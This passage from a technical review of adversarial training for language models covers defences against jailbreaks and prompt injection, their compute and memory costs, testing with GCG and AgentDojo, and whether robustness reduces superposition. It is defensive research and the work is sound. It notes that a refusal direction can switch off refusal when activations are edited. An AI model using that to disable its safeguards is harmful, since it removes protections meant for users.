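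The size of the perturbation also matters, but there is no general rule for choosing it. In the LAT runs on film reviews, the best size was 0.5 for Pythia and 1.0 for Llama, both at layer 4, and 1.5 for Qwen at layer 8. Xhonneux and colleagues report contradictory effects. In their main text, larger perturbations make Gemma more robust and less useful. In their appendix, raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 lowers the attacker's GCG loss from about 14.9 to almost zero, which means less robustness, while the MMLU score rises from 0 to about 0.39. The main text is more plausible, because training against a stronger attack should produce a more robust model. In both versions, a fairly small change in ε can separate a useless model from a vulnerable one, so anyone who uses continuous attacks has to tune the perturbation size against real text attacks.

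Continuous training is therefore a reasonable substitute when the model can recognise what it should refuse and the attack leaves that content visible, as GCG suffixes do with harmful requests. It is also promising for classifying long texts when the attack is a short suffix. It is much less dependable when the attacker can rewrite the request or when the task depends on exact tokens. For prompt injection, the strong results so far come from training on text.

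### Robustness and features

Even when robustness carries over to text, an effect on features may not. On Llama, LAT-ReFT reduced GCG's success rate on film reviews from 97% to 15% by training a small edit at layer 8 while keeping the model's existing weights frozen. For any input, the layers before the edit compute the same activations as they did before training, so a researcher looking for clearer features in those layers would find no change.

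Conversely, training on continuous attacks could in principle make features overlap less even in a model that GCG can still fool, as it fooled the LAT model on passwords. The argument from toy models that adversarial training should reduce superposition concerns small changes to vectors, and continuous attacks are closer to these than text attacks are. An attack success rate can't confirm or rule out either possibility, so researchers have to measure the features themselves.

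## Why experiments stay small

Researchers who want to measure the features of adversarially trained language models are limited to models they have enough compute to train, and so far these have been small. The table lists the main published runs from 2024 to 2026. Some GPU-hour figures cover a single training run, while others cover all of a study's experiments. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study and method | Largest model | Weights trained | Precision | Updates | Hardware | GPU-hours | Test prompts per attack |
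|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 7B | – | – | 500 | 8 A100s | 128, one run | 400 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | 7B | LoRA | 4-bit | 780 | V100s and A100s | at least 1,904, all experiments | 40 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | 3.8B | LoRA | 4-bit | 360 | V100s and A100s | included above | 40 |
| He and colleagues, LAT | 8B | All | 16-bit | – | H200s, L40Ss and A6000s | about 800, all experiments | 100 |
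| He and colleagues, CAT | 8B | LoRA | 4-bit | – | as for LAT | included above | 100 |
| He and colleagues, R2D2 variant | 8B | All | 16-bit | 1,000 | as for LAT | included above | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, SecPO | 8B | LoRA | 16-bit | 75 | 16 H200s | 288, one run | 1,024 |
| Chen and colleagues, SecPO on saved attacks | 27B | LoRA | 16-bit | 300 | 8 H200s | 56, one run | 1,024 |

SecPO's update counts come from one pass through 19,157 examples, in batches of 256 for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one. Sheshadri and colleagues worked on a similar scale, and each of their jailbreak runs on Llama 3 8B took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

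None of the runs that searched for attacks during training used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model could be larger only because its training reused attacks found against an 8-billion-parameter model. Companies may well have trained bigger models this way, since Chen and colleagues note that production-scale recipes for adversarial training against prompt injection remain proprietary. The table therefore mostly shows what academic groups can do.

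### Compute for the search

The inner loop is the most direct reason experiments stay small. If a method multiplies compute by eight, a researcher with a fixed compute budget can train only a model an eighth of the size, or train on an eighth as many tokens.

He and colleagues had to cut their R2D2 training short for this reason. They planned up to eight rounds, with 32 GCG steps per attack in the last, but chose the number of rounds for each model according to the compute available. Llama's training stopped after five rounds, so none of its attacks had more than 23 steps. This is another reason to be cautious about R2D2's poor result on that model.

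SecPO shows how much time a search can add even when it doesn't use GCG. Each update required 240 attack attempts on each of 256 examples, or 61,440 attempts, and took about 14 minutes on 16 GPUs. Over the whole run, training averaged 54 GPU-seconds per example. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks took 10.5 GPU-seconds per example. After adjusting for model size, training with the search took about 17 times as much GPU time per example. GPU time is an imprecise measure of compute here, because some GPUs presumably sat idle while the program waited for the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. The fees for those models are an additional cost.

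Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking their 19,157 examples would take about 319 GPU-hours before any training, whereas their entire run, which used a different kind of search, took 288. They also considered training an attacker model by reinforcement learning alongside the defended one, but judged this almost infeasible outside the leading commercial laboratories.

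### Why adapters save little compute

Most of these studies train LoRA adapters, and Xhonneux and colleagues cite the computational complexity of full fine-tuning as their reason. Adapters reduce the compute needed to update the weights, but not the compute needed to search for attacks.

With ten PGD steps, the search takes 40NT. Training on both the original and the attacked example then adds 12NT if all the weights change, or 8NT with adapters. The totals are 52NT and 48NT, a saving of only 8%. More searching makes the saving smaller still:

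| Search per example | All weights | LoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one loss | 6NT | 4NT | 33% |
| One PGD step, two losses | 16NT | 12NT | 25% |
| Ten PGD steps, two losses | 52NT | 48NT | 8% |
| Five GCG steps, two losses | 5,152NT | 5,148NT | 0.1% |

Storing the weights at 4-bit precision doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, and the program has to convert the weights back to a higher precision before doing them.

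### Memory

Adapters mainly save GPU memory. In the usual setup with the Adam optimiser, training takes 16 bytes per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages that Adam keeps take 8 in total. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB card.

With LoRA, only the adapters need gradients and optimiser state. The next table assumes adapters with 39 million parameters. This is about 0.56% of the model, the same share that He and colleagues trained in their CAT version of Llama.

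| Memory for a 7B model | All weights | LoRA, 16-bit | LoRA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters | 14 GB | 14.1 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| More precise copy of the trained weights | 28 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 56 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | 14.6 GB | 4.1 GB |

Adapters also help methods such as CAPO and SecPO, which compare the model being trained with the original. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the program doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

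These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a forward pass stores for the backward pass. Activations can take up more memory than everything else. He et al. measured peak memory on Qwen 2.5 3B with batches of four texts of up to 512 tokens each. LAT reached 56.4 GB when training all the weights, and CAT with adapters reached 51.2 GB, only 9% less. On Pythia, which has less than half as many parameters, both methods peaked at about 25 GB.

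By the count above, the weights, adapters and optimiser state in the Qwen CAT run should take less than 7 GB. Most of the other 44 GB was presumably activations. CAT attacks the embeddings and has adapters throughout the network, so its backward passes need activations from every layer. The LAT and CAT runs also used different codebases, which may store activations and optimiser state differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adapters.

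LAT-ReFT, the version of LAT that trains a small edit to the hidden states, peaked at only 14.8 GB on the same model. Both its edit and its attack are at layer 18, so the program doesn't need to store activations from the layers below. Much of the memory saving therefore comes from the edit's position in the model, as well as its small size.

Researchers have other ways to fit a large model into memory. They can split the weights and optimiser state across several cards, which also works for full fine-tuning but requires more hardware. They can also keep only some activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass, as Chen and colleagues did for both their models. Recomputing saves memory but adds roughly one extra forward pass of compute.

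### Testing can take longer than training

Researchers still have to test a trained model by attacking it with text, which can take far more compute than training it with a continuous method. A CAT run of 780 updates at 3.2 seconds each takes 42 minutes on one A100. R2D2's developers measured 20 minutes per GCG attack. At that rate, attacking 40 test requests takes 13 GPU-hours, about 19 times as long as the CAT training. Attacking the 400 requests used to test R2D2 would take 133 GPU-hours, slightly more than the R2D2 training run.

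This helps explain why Xhonneux and colleagues needed at least 1,904 GPU-hours for models that each took less than an hour to train. They don't break the total down, and the older V100s would have been slower, but even 50 training runs of 42 minutes take only 35 hours. To save compute, they also cut the tests of general ability to 100 questions per MMLU subject.

He et al. tested more examples (100), but their 10-step GCG attack takes only about 2,600NT. Running the default attack on the same examples would have taken nearly 200 times as much compute for each model they tested.

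Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds on two, or 5%, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. A study with 40 requests can therefore show that a defence reduced GCG's success rate from 75% to 5%, but it can't reliably rank two good defences. The same problem affects some comparisons with 100 examples, such as GCG's success rates of 2% against LAT and 8% against CAT on Llama. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many examples.

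A robust model also takes longer to test than a weak one, because an attack can usually stop once it succeeds. Chen and colleagues allowed each of two adaptive attacks up to 800 attempts per example on 1,024 examples. If neither attack succeeded, testing one model would take about 1.6 million attempts, more than a third of the 4.6 million in the entire training search. Their third adaptive attack requires training a new attacker model for every model tested.

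In AgentDojo, each attempt runs a complete task, which may involve several tool calls. Successful attacks on the SecPO version of Qwen took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 on average, compared with 109 attempts and $5.92 for a less robust version. Chen and colleagues have since released a version of this test that uses cheaper attacker and judge models. Running all 80 cases costs less than $200, even if every attack fails.

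### Sweeps and repeated runs

Adversarial training has more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning, such as the size of the perturbation, the number of attack steps and, for LAT, the layer to perturb. The best values differ between models, so a study of five models may need five separate searches.

Trying three perturbation sizes and three loss settings for CAT, with three random seeds for each combination, takes 27 runs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model 27 times takes about 19 GPU-hours in total, while testing all 27 models with GCG on 40 requests each takes 360. With 400 requests each, the tests would take 3,600 GPU-hours, almost twice the minimum that Xhonneux and colleagues report for their whole study.

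Researchers limit compute by testing fewer models and settings. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the perturbation size and the strength of the preference loss across only seven models, all versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They compared the models using GCG's loss as a proxy for its success rate. They expect a more thorough search would find considerably better combinations of robustness and usefulness. Chen and colleagues likewise say that adaptive attacks take so much compute that they could not systematically check how much their results depend on the settings.

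Repeated runs are even rarer. Sheshadri et al. averaged their Llama 3 results over three runs, but R2D2's results come from one run, and He et al. give a single figure for each configuration. Without repeats, a reader can't tell whether a difference of a few percentage points comes from the method or from the random seed. The confidence intervals above cover only the choice of test requests, so variation between runs adds to the uncertainty from small test sets.

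A group could save compute by testing most runs with a continuous attack and using GCG only on the best few. For each new model and method, it would need to check that the continuous attack ranks runs in a similar order to text attacks.

### Forced limits and habits

Of these limits, only the compute for the search comes from adversarial training itself. Any method claimed to resist jailbreaks must be tested with strong text attacks, even if its training involves no attacks. The memory limit applies to any fine-tuning of a large model, and newer hardware has eased it. At 16 bytes per parameter, the Llama model that He and colleagues trained in full needs about 120 GB before activations, which fits on a 141 GB H200. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,120 GB, or fourteen 80 GB cards, whether or not the training was adversarial.

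Other limits have more to do with habit than compute. CAT runs are short, though a run ten times as long would take only seven hours on one A100. The amount of training data may be a better reason to stop early. Xhonneux and colleagues trained on roughly 1,250 harmful requests five times over, and further repetition could easily make the model refuse anything that resembles them. A longer run would probably need a larger and more varied set of requests, which they suggest for future work.

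Using 4-bit adapters on the smallest models is also a choice. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter takes 32 GB for a model with 2 billion parameters, so Xhonneux and colleagues could probably have trained all of Gemma's weights on their 80 GB cards. Using one recipe for every model made their experiments simpler and easier to compare. For a study of features, however, training all of a small model's weights might be more informative than training an adapter on a larger one, and it would take only 8% more compute per attacked example with ten PGD steps.

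The limit on model size is the hardest to classify. Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the compute to include models of 70 billion parameters or more. If running time grew in proportion to model size, a CAT run on a 70-billion-parameter model would take only about 7 GPU-hours, although it would probably need several GPUs and run less efficiently. Attacking the model with GCG on 40 requests would take another 133 GPU-hours. The 27-run sweep described above would then take about 3,800 GPU-hours, twice the minimum they report for their whole study, with 95% of that spent on testing.

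## What adapters and short fine-tunes can show about features

Most studies that fit these budgets train an adapter on a pretrained model for a few hundred updates, whereas the image networks behind the interpretability claim seem to have been attacked throughout training. If an adapter study finds no clearer features, the interpretation of that result depends on how much an adapter, or a short fine-tune of all the weights, can change what a model has already learned.

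### What a rank-16 update can change

A LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in W.

The update's low rank limits the adapter more than its number of entries does. For an input vector x, the adapter changes the matrix's output by B(Ax). The product Ax is only 16 numbers, one for each row of A. If x is perpendicular to all 16 rows, the output doesn't change. For any other x, the change lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 output dimensions. A random feature direction has only about 6% of its length in the subspace spanned by A's rows. Training doesn't choose those rows at random, so an adapter can strongly affect a few features, but it can't adjust thousands independently.

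Superposition depends on how much features overlap. If the columns of U are the feature directions entering the matrix, the overlaps between their outputs are the entries of (WU)ᵀ(WU). The adapter changes these by

Uᵀ [ WᵀBA + AᵀBᵀ(W + BA) ] U

Each of the two terms in the brackets has rank at most 16, so the whole change has rank at most 32. 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and the adapter can change their overlaps only in a pattern built from 32 components. Removing many unrelated overlaps would generally require a change of much higher rank.

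Deleting a feature is easier. If u is a feature direction of length one, the rank-one update BA = −(Wu)uᵀ makes the adapted matrix's output for u zero. A rank-16 adapter can delete up to 16 independent directions this way, although features that overlap with them also lose part of their output. Deletion matters here because *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction in superposition in toy models to robust networks representing fewer features.

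These limits apply to each matrix separately. Adapters usually sit in many layers, and a change in an early layer alters the inputs to every later one. Because the network is nonlinear, a low-rank change in the weights can also produce a change in the activations that isn't low-rank. Low rank therefore makes an adapter less likely to reorganise the features wholesale, but doesn't rule it out.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

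Fine-tuning often changes little inside a model even when it updates all the weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied models on artificial tasks defined by explicit rules, and reports that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a model had learned in pretraining. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, called a "wrapper", so an ability that seemed lost was still there. Further fine-tuning on a related task brought the ability back within a few gradient steps.

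These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and adversarial fine-tuning may change a model more deeply. Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiments offer slight evidence that it does. But retraining still restored more than half of the lost performance after latent adversarial training (LAT), which looks more like suppressing existing capabilities than rebuilding the model.

LoRA also changes weights differently from full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the two using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After LoRA training, the ten highest-ranking directions included some that were nearly perpendicular to all the directions of the pretrained matrix, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned models had none in their top ten. The intruder dimensions grew and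 changed direction as LoRA training continued. LoRA at rank 2,048 on LLaMA2-7B didn't produce them, but at that rank the two thin matrices LoRA trains for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix together have as many entries as the weight matrix itself.

LoRA usually changes a model's behaviour less than full fine-tuning does. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, reports that models trained with LoRA stay closer to their pretrained knowledge, shift their token predictions less and forget less. This is compatible with LoRA adding prominent new directions to a model's weight matrices, because a prominent direction can still matter for only a narrow range of inputs.

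Both findings make a feature study harder to interpret. LoRA's smaller effect on behaviour suggests that an adapter may leave most features unchanged. When an adapter does add a strong new direction, a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations could pick up a change caused by LoRA rather than by the attacks. A researcher can separate the two effects only by training a second adapter on the same data without attacks.

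### Robustness with the model frozen

LAT-ReFT shows how robust a model can become with almost no change to its weights. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to classify film reviews, He and colleagues froze it and trained an edit at layer 8. The edit has about 524,000 parameters, or 0.0066% of the model, roughly as many as four of the rank-16 adapters described above. It cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 15% and that of random suffixes from 93% to 5%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 98%.

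Nothing changes before layer 8, so finding the same features in those layers with and without the defence would not show whether adversarial training can make features clearer.

Activations after layer 8 can change, but they don't have to for the defence to work well. If the edit undid the attack perfectly, every later layer would receive the same input as it would without the attack, and so compute the same features. An adapter spread over the whole network has more freedom than this edit, but it could still learn a similar correction.

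A robust language model with unchanged features is therefore no evidence against the interpretability claim, which is about what happens when attacks shape the features. The result does count against the stronger claim that a model can't become robust unless its features become clearer. This evidence is limited because He and colleagues' main tests used only attacks that add a short suffix, and the edit covered the positions where the suffix appeared.

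### Image encoders that changed after fine-tuning

The best evidence that adversarial training can change an already trained model comes from work on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) fine-tuned all 88 million parameters of one CLIP image encoder against attacks on pixels and kept the text encoder frozen. Each update used five PGD steps and, by the earlier formula, took about 4.3 times the compute of an ordinary step on the image encoder. They kept the perturbations small, at an average of about 1 part in 255 per pixel, because they worried that a stronger attack would make CLIP forget what it had learned.

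They then computed how each pixel should change to make an image better match a given text. For the original CLIP, the result had no visible relation to the text, but for the fine-tuned version it showed parts of what the text described. They also used CLIP to guide a drawing program. Without the usual averaging over many altered views of the picture, drawings guided by the original CLIP were unrecognisable. Other CLIP models picked the right prompt out of 100 for these drawings only 1% to 2% of the time, about chance level. Drawings guided by the fine-tuned version were much better.

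Part of this effect doesn't require changing the features. The original CLIP's gradients looked somewhat more meaningful when Ganz and Elad averaged over noisy copies of the image. The remaining improvement also has limits. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that pictures made with CLIPAG are often unrealistic and still depend heavily on averaging over altered views.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, provide measurements as well as pictures. They fine-tuned image encoders on ImageNet with two methods. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image to the text of its correct label. FARE uses no labels and minimises

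max over δ of ‖ φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ) ‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training. The attacked image should thus get the vector that the original encoder gave the clean image.

Croce and colleagues tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a set of questions about which of two images is more like a third. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each encoder's choice matched people's. DINO is an image encoder trained without text, so TeCoA doesn't apply to it.

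| Encoder | Original | After FARE | After TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | – |

Agreement rose for every encoder, though only slightly for DINO. Croce and colleagues also started from a noisy grey picture and changed its pixels until the encoder's vector for it matched that of a chosen photograph. This produced noise with the original CLIP, but with the robust versions it produced recognisable copies of the photograph, including small details such as lettering, from a vector of only 640 numbers.

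Ordinary training can produce similar agreement with human judgements, so the NIGHTS scores alone don't show that attacks had a distinctive effect on the features. When Croce and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on human judgements from NIGHTS, without attacks, the original ViT-B/32 encoder reached 94.8% and the FARE version 95.3%. Under attack, the original's accuracy was still only 0.5%, compared with 80.8% for the FARE version.

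The reconstructions are more distinctive, but FARE trains the encoder to match the original encoder's output, so it doesn't push the encoder to find new features for its final layer. Much of the change may therefore be in how strongly the existing features respond to meaningless pixel patterns. That would make the features easier to visualise without reducing their overlap. Neither CLIP study measured superposition.

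The CLIP results show that a later fine-tune can change features learned in pretraining. They are weaker evidence for what an adapter could do to a language model, because Ganz and Elad trained every weight of the encoder on batches of 40,960 images, whereas a typical CAT run trains adapters on batches of 64 examples. The visual tests also have no direct equivalent for text.

### Refusal in Llama 2 after LAT

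*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with two versions adversarially trained using adapters, one against attacks on the embeddings and one with LAT at layer 4. The study computed the difference between the activations for each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. If all the differences pointed the same way, one direction would account for 100% of the variation.

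A second test measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after its own refusal direction, computed at layer 14, was removed from the hidden states throughout the network.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained against embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Trained with LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

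After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. Refusal became more concentrated, mostly because the second direction grew, whereas Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread it over more directions. The refusal direction from the LAT model also worked best for switching off refusal in all three models. This is equally useful to researchers who want to find where a model represents refusal and to attackers who can edit activations.

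The LAT model refused 16.9% of the time and the original 20.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The change in concentration is much larger, but the study has no adapter trained without attacks, so some of the change could come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the attacks. The version trained against embedding attacks is a partial control, since it also used an adapter and its structure stayed close to the original's. The study has only one adapter of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs.

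The study still shows that an adapter can noticeably reorganise how a 7-billion-parameter model represents one behaviour, refusal. Safety training had already shaped refusal, and it may be unusually easy to change, so the study doesn't show that features in general become clearer.

### Features in GPT-2 after adversarial training

The most direct test so far updated all the weights of a much smaller model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens of web text. One version was trained normally. Six others used ten PGD steps on the token embeddings, following the general setup of CAT, with one version for each combination of three perturbation sizes and two weightings of the adversarial loss. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order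 for 1,908 updates.

This is far more training on attacked inputs than a typical fine-tune provides. The CAT runs on larger models attacked about 6,240 requests of up to 256 tokens each. That is at most 1.6 million tokens, less than 1/600 as many. The compute was manageable because the model was small. Ten PGD steps and two losses take 52NT floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, or about 14 hours on one A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 800 GPU-hours for the same number of tokens.

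Elimadi compared the ordinary version with the most robust of the six. An attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Elimadi then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model to reconstruct the activations entering block 8. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, or about 12% lower with the activations rescaled to a common size.

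A lower reconstruction error may indicate less superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that a sparse autoencoder of fixed size has more difficulty reconstructing a model's activations when the model has more overlapping features. The paper also reports lower error in adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Other changes in the activations could also lower the error, but the paper doesn't suggest any.

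The robust GPT-2 also used fewer features on two specific tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time, but 1,196 features were active at the relevant words in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. The reduction was 36% on a task about putting years in order, but the robust model was worse at that task, so it may have used fewer features because it was doing less of the task.

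Fewer features didn't always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi also looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections between parts of the model that reproduce its behaviour on the name task. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each model needed to recover a given share of the behaviour. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the counts are approximate.

| Share of behaviour recovered | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
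|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The circuit needed to account for almost all of the behaviour was four to eight times smaller in the robust model than in the ordinary one, but the circuit needed for a rough account was smaller in the ordinary model. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four adversarial versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and again with a different collection of web text.

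These results weaken the idea that pretraining fixes a language model's features. But they are modest, and the repeated runs varied only the sparse autoencoder, not the training of GPT-2. The measurements count features and connections, and don't show whether individual features are easier for a person to understand. Elimadi trained all the weights, so the results also don't show whether an adapter could have had the same effect.

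### Which results of an adapter study would count

A study could settle that by training four versions of one model on the same data: two with adapters and two by updating all the weights, with and without attacks in each case. The researcher would then train sparse autoencoders on each version at the same layer.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Adapters with attacks give clearer features than adapters without | Evidence for the claim, and a sign that low-rank changes are enough |
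| Both adapter versions change the features equally | An effect of LoRA or the data, not of the attacks |
| Adapters with attacks make the model robust but leave its features alone | Very little, since a model can become robust without feature changes |
| Adapters with attacks change neither robustness nor features | The training was too weak to test the claim |
| Attacks make features clearer with all weights trained, but not with adapters | The adapter was the limit |
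| Attacks make the model robust but its features no clearer, even with all weights trained on a billion tokens | Evidence against the claim for models that are already pretrained |

A positive result from an adapter study would therefore be much more informative than a negative one. A negative result is informative only if the measurement is precise enough to detect a small effect. Elimadi's measurement was precise enough, because the difference in reconstruction error was about 14 times the larger of the two standard deviations across sparse autoencoder runs. A study with a single autoencoder for each model could easily miss a 2.65% change or mistake noise for one.

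*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training can increase the number of features when a network has capacity to spare, so a study should not judge success by that number alone. It should also check how well people can interpret the features.

Researchers could also raise the adapter's rank, for example from 16 to 256 to 2,048, and see whether features change more. This would add little compute per step, because the attack search uses most of it at any rank. If features became steadily clearer as rank increased, a null result at rank 16 would be due to the adapter's low rank. If features stayed the same even when all the weights were trained, the remaining possibility would be that attacks have to start before the features form.

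## Training small models from scratch instead

Training a small network adversarially from the first step lets researchers test whether attacks have to start before the features form. Such a network has no pretrained features to undo, training can change every weight, and its small size leaves enough compute for repeated runs. Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that don't process language. Of the four recent studies in the table, only Elimadi's attacked a language model during training, and that model was already pretrained.

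| Study | Networks attacked in training | Data | Attack | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* | Toy networks and ResNet-18 | Artificial features, ImageNet photographs | One gradient step for the toy networks | None |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | Image classifiers, up to ResNet-18 | Small images of digits, clothing and objects | PGD | Pythia-70M, measured but not attacked |
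| *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* | Toy networks | Artificial features | One gradient step | None |
| Elimadi, on circuit size | GPT-2 Small | Web text | Ten PGD steps on embeddings | Yes, already pretrained |

### Fewer features in toy networks

The toy networks are useful because a researcher can count their features exactly. In the version that Gorton and Lewis used, each input x is a list of 100 features, most of them zero at any one time. The network squeezes the list into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct it:

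h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of trained offsets. Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The column's length is about one if the network stores the feature and about zero if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖², is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. That ratio is 1 for a network that stores 20 features. It is 2 for a network that stores 40, which requires superposition.

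Gorton and Lewis trained networks at many levels of sparsity, with and without attacks. Their attack added a little noise to the input and then took one gradient step, for a total change 10% as long as the input. For the adversarially trained networks, half of the training loss came from attacked inputs and half from unaltered ones. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between two features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

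The robust networks also withstood attacks better than expected from the amount of superposition they still had. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others. If so, counting features per dimension doesn't measure everything that adversarial training changes.

Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same toy network to study which features are dropped. It counts a feature as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, with features absent 78% to 90% of the time.

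Elimadi chose those four levels because the difference showed up consistently there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when features were absent 70% of the time or less, and kept all of them when features were absent at least 98% of the time. The second case could matter for language models, whose features seem to be very sparse. In Elimadi's later GPT-2 experiment, a typical sparse autoencoder feature was absent 99.7% of the time. GPT-2 has far more features and dimensions than the toy network, so the comparison is loose, but the toy result gives no reason to expect dropped features at that sparsity.

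A second experiment made the features unequal. Thirty "robust" features had values of up to 6, and 70 "non-robust" features had values of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

The match is less surprising given the size of the attack. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active in each input, with values near 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9.4. An attack of 10% is then about 0.94, nearly five times a weak feature's largest possible value. At 78% sparsity, the attack is nearly seven times that value. It can erase or imitate any weak feature, so a network gains little by storing one. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that the attack can overwhelm. In a real network, features presumably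 vary much more gradually in strength, and it isn't clear how many would be weak enough to be overwhelmed.

### More features in some image classifiers

In real networks, researchers don't know the true features and have to estimate superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated each feature's share p of the total activation. They then computed the number of effective features:

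F = exp( −Σ p ln p )

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2, because the layer mostly uses one feature. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the estimate of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues trained simple networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 against PGD attacks of increasing size. When the networks had to distinguish two classes of image, the number of effective features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. The researchers conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is already short.

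The effect also varied between layers of the same network. In ResNet-18, trained on a ten-class collection of small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. A study that measured only one layer could therefore have reported either a loss or a gain. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the gain in the deep layers.

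Bereska and colleagues list several patterns that this account doesn't explain. In some networks, a moderate attack increased the number of features and a stronger one reduced it below the starting point. Some simple networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet results also come from ResNet-18, but they suggest less superposition after adversarial training. The difference could come from the task, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and would leave the same network less spare capacity. It could also come from the measure. F depends on how evenly activity is spread, so a network that stores fewer features could still score higher if it uses them more evenly.

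Predicting web text is hard for a small model, so on this account adversarial training should reduce the number of features in a small language model. In one passage, Bereska and colleagues estimate that an early layer of Pythia-70M has 5,600 effective features, and in another they estimate about 10,000. Both figures are more than ten times the layer's width, so the model has many features it could lose, but they didn't train it adversarially. Elimadi's GPT-2 result fits the prediction, although that experiment didn't calculate F.

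### Text encoders pretrained against attacks

Adversarial pretraining of a transformer on text goes back at least to *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which presented a method called ALUM and used it to pretrain BERT, a text encoder. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of each gap, whereas a generative model predicts the next word from the preceding ones.

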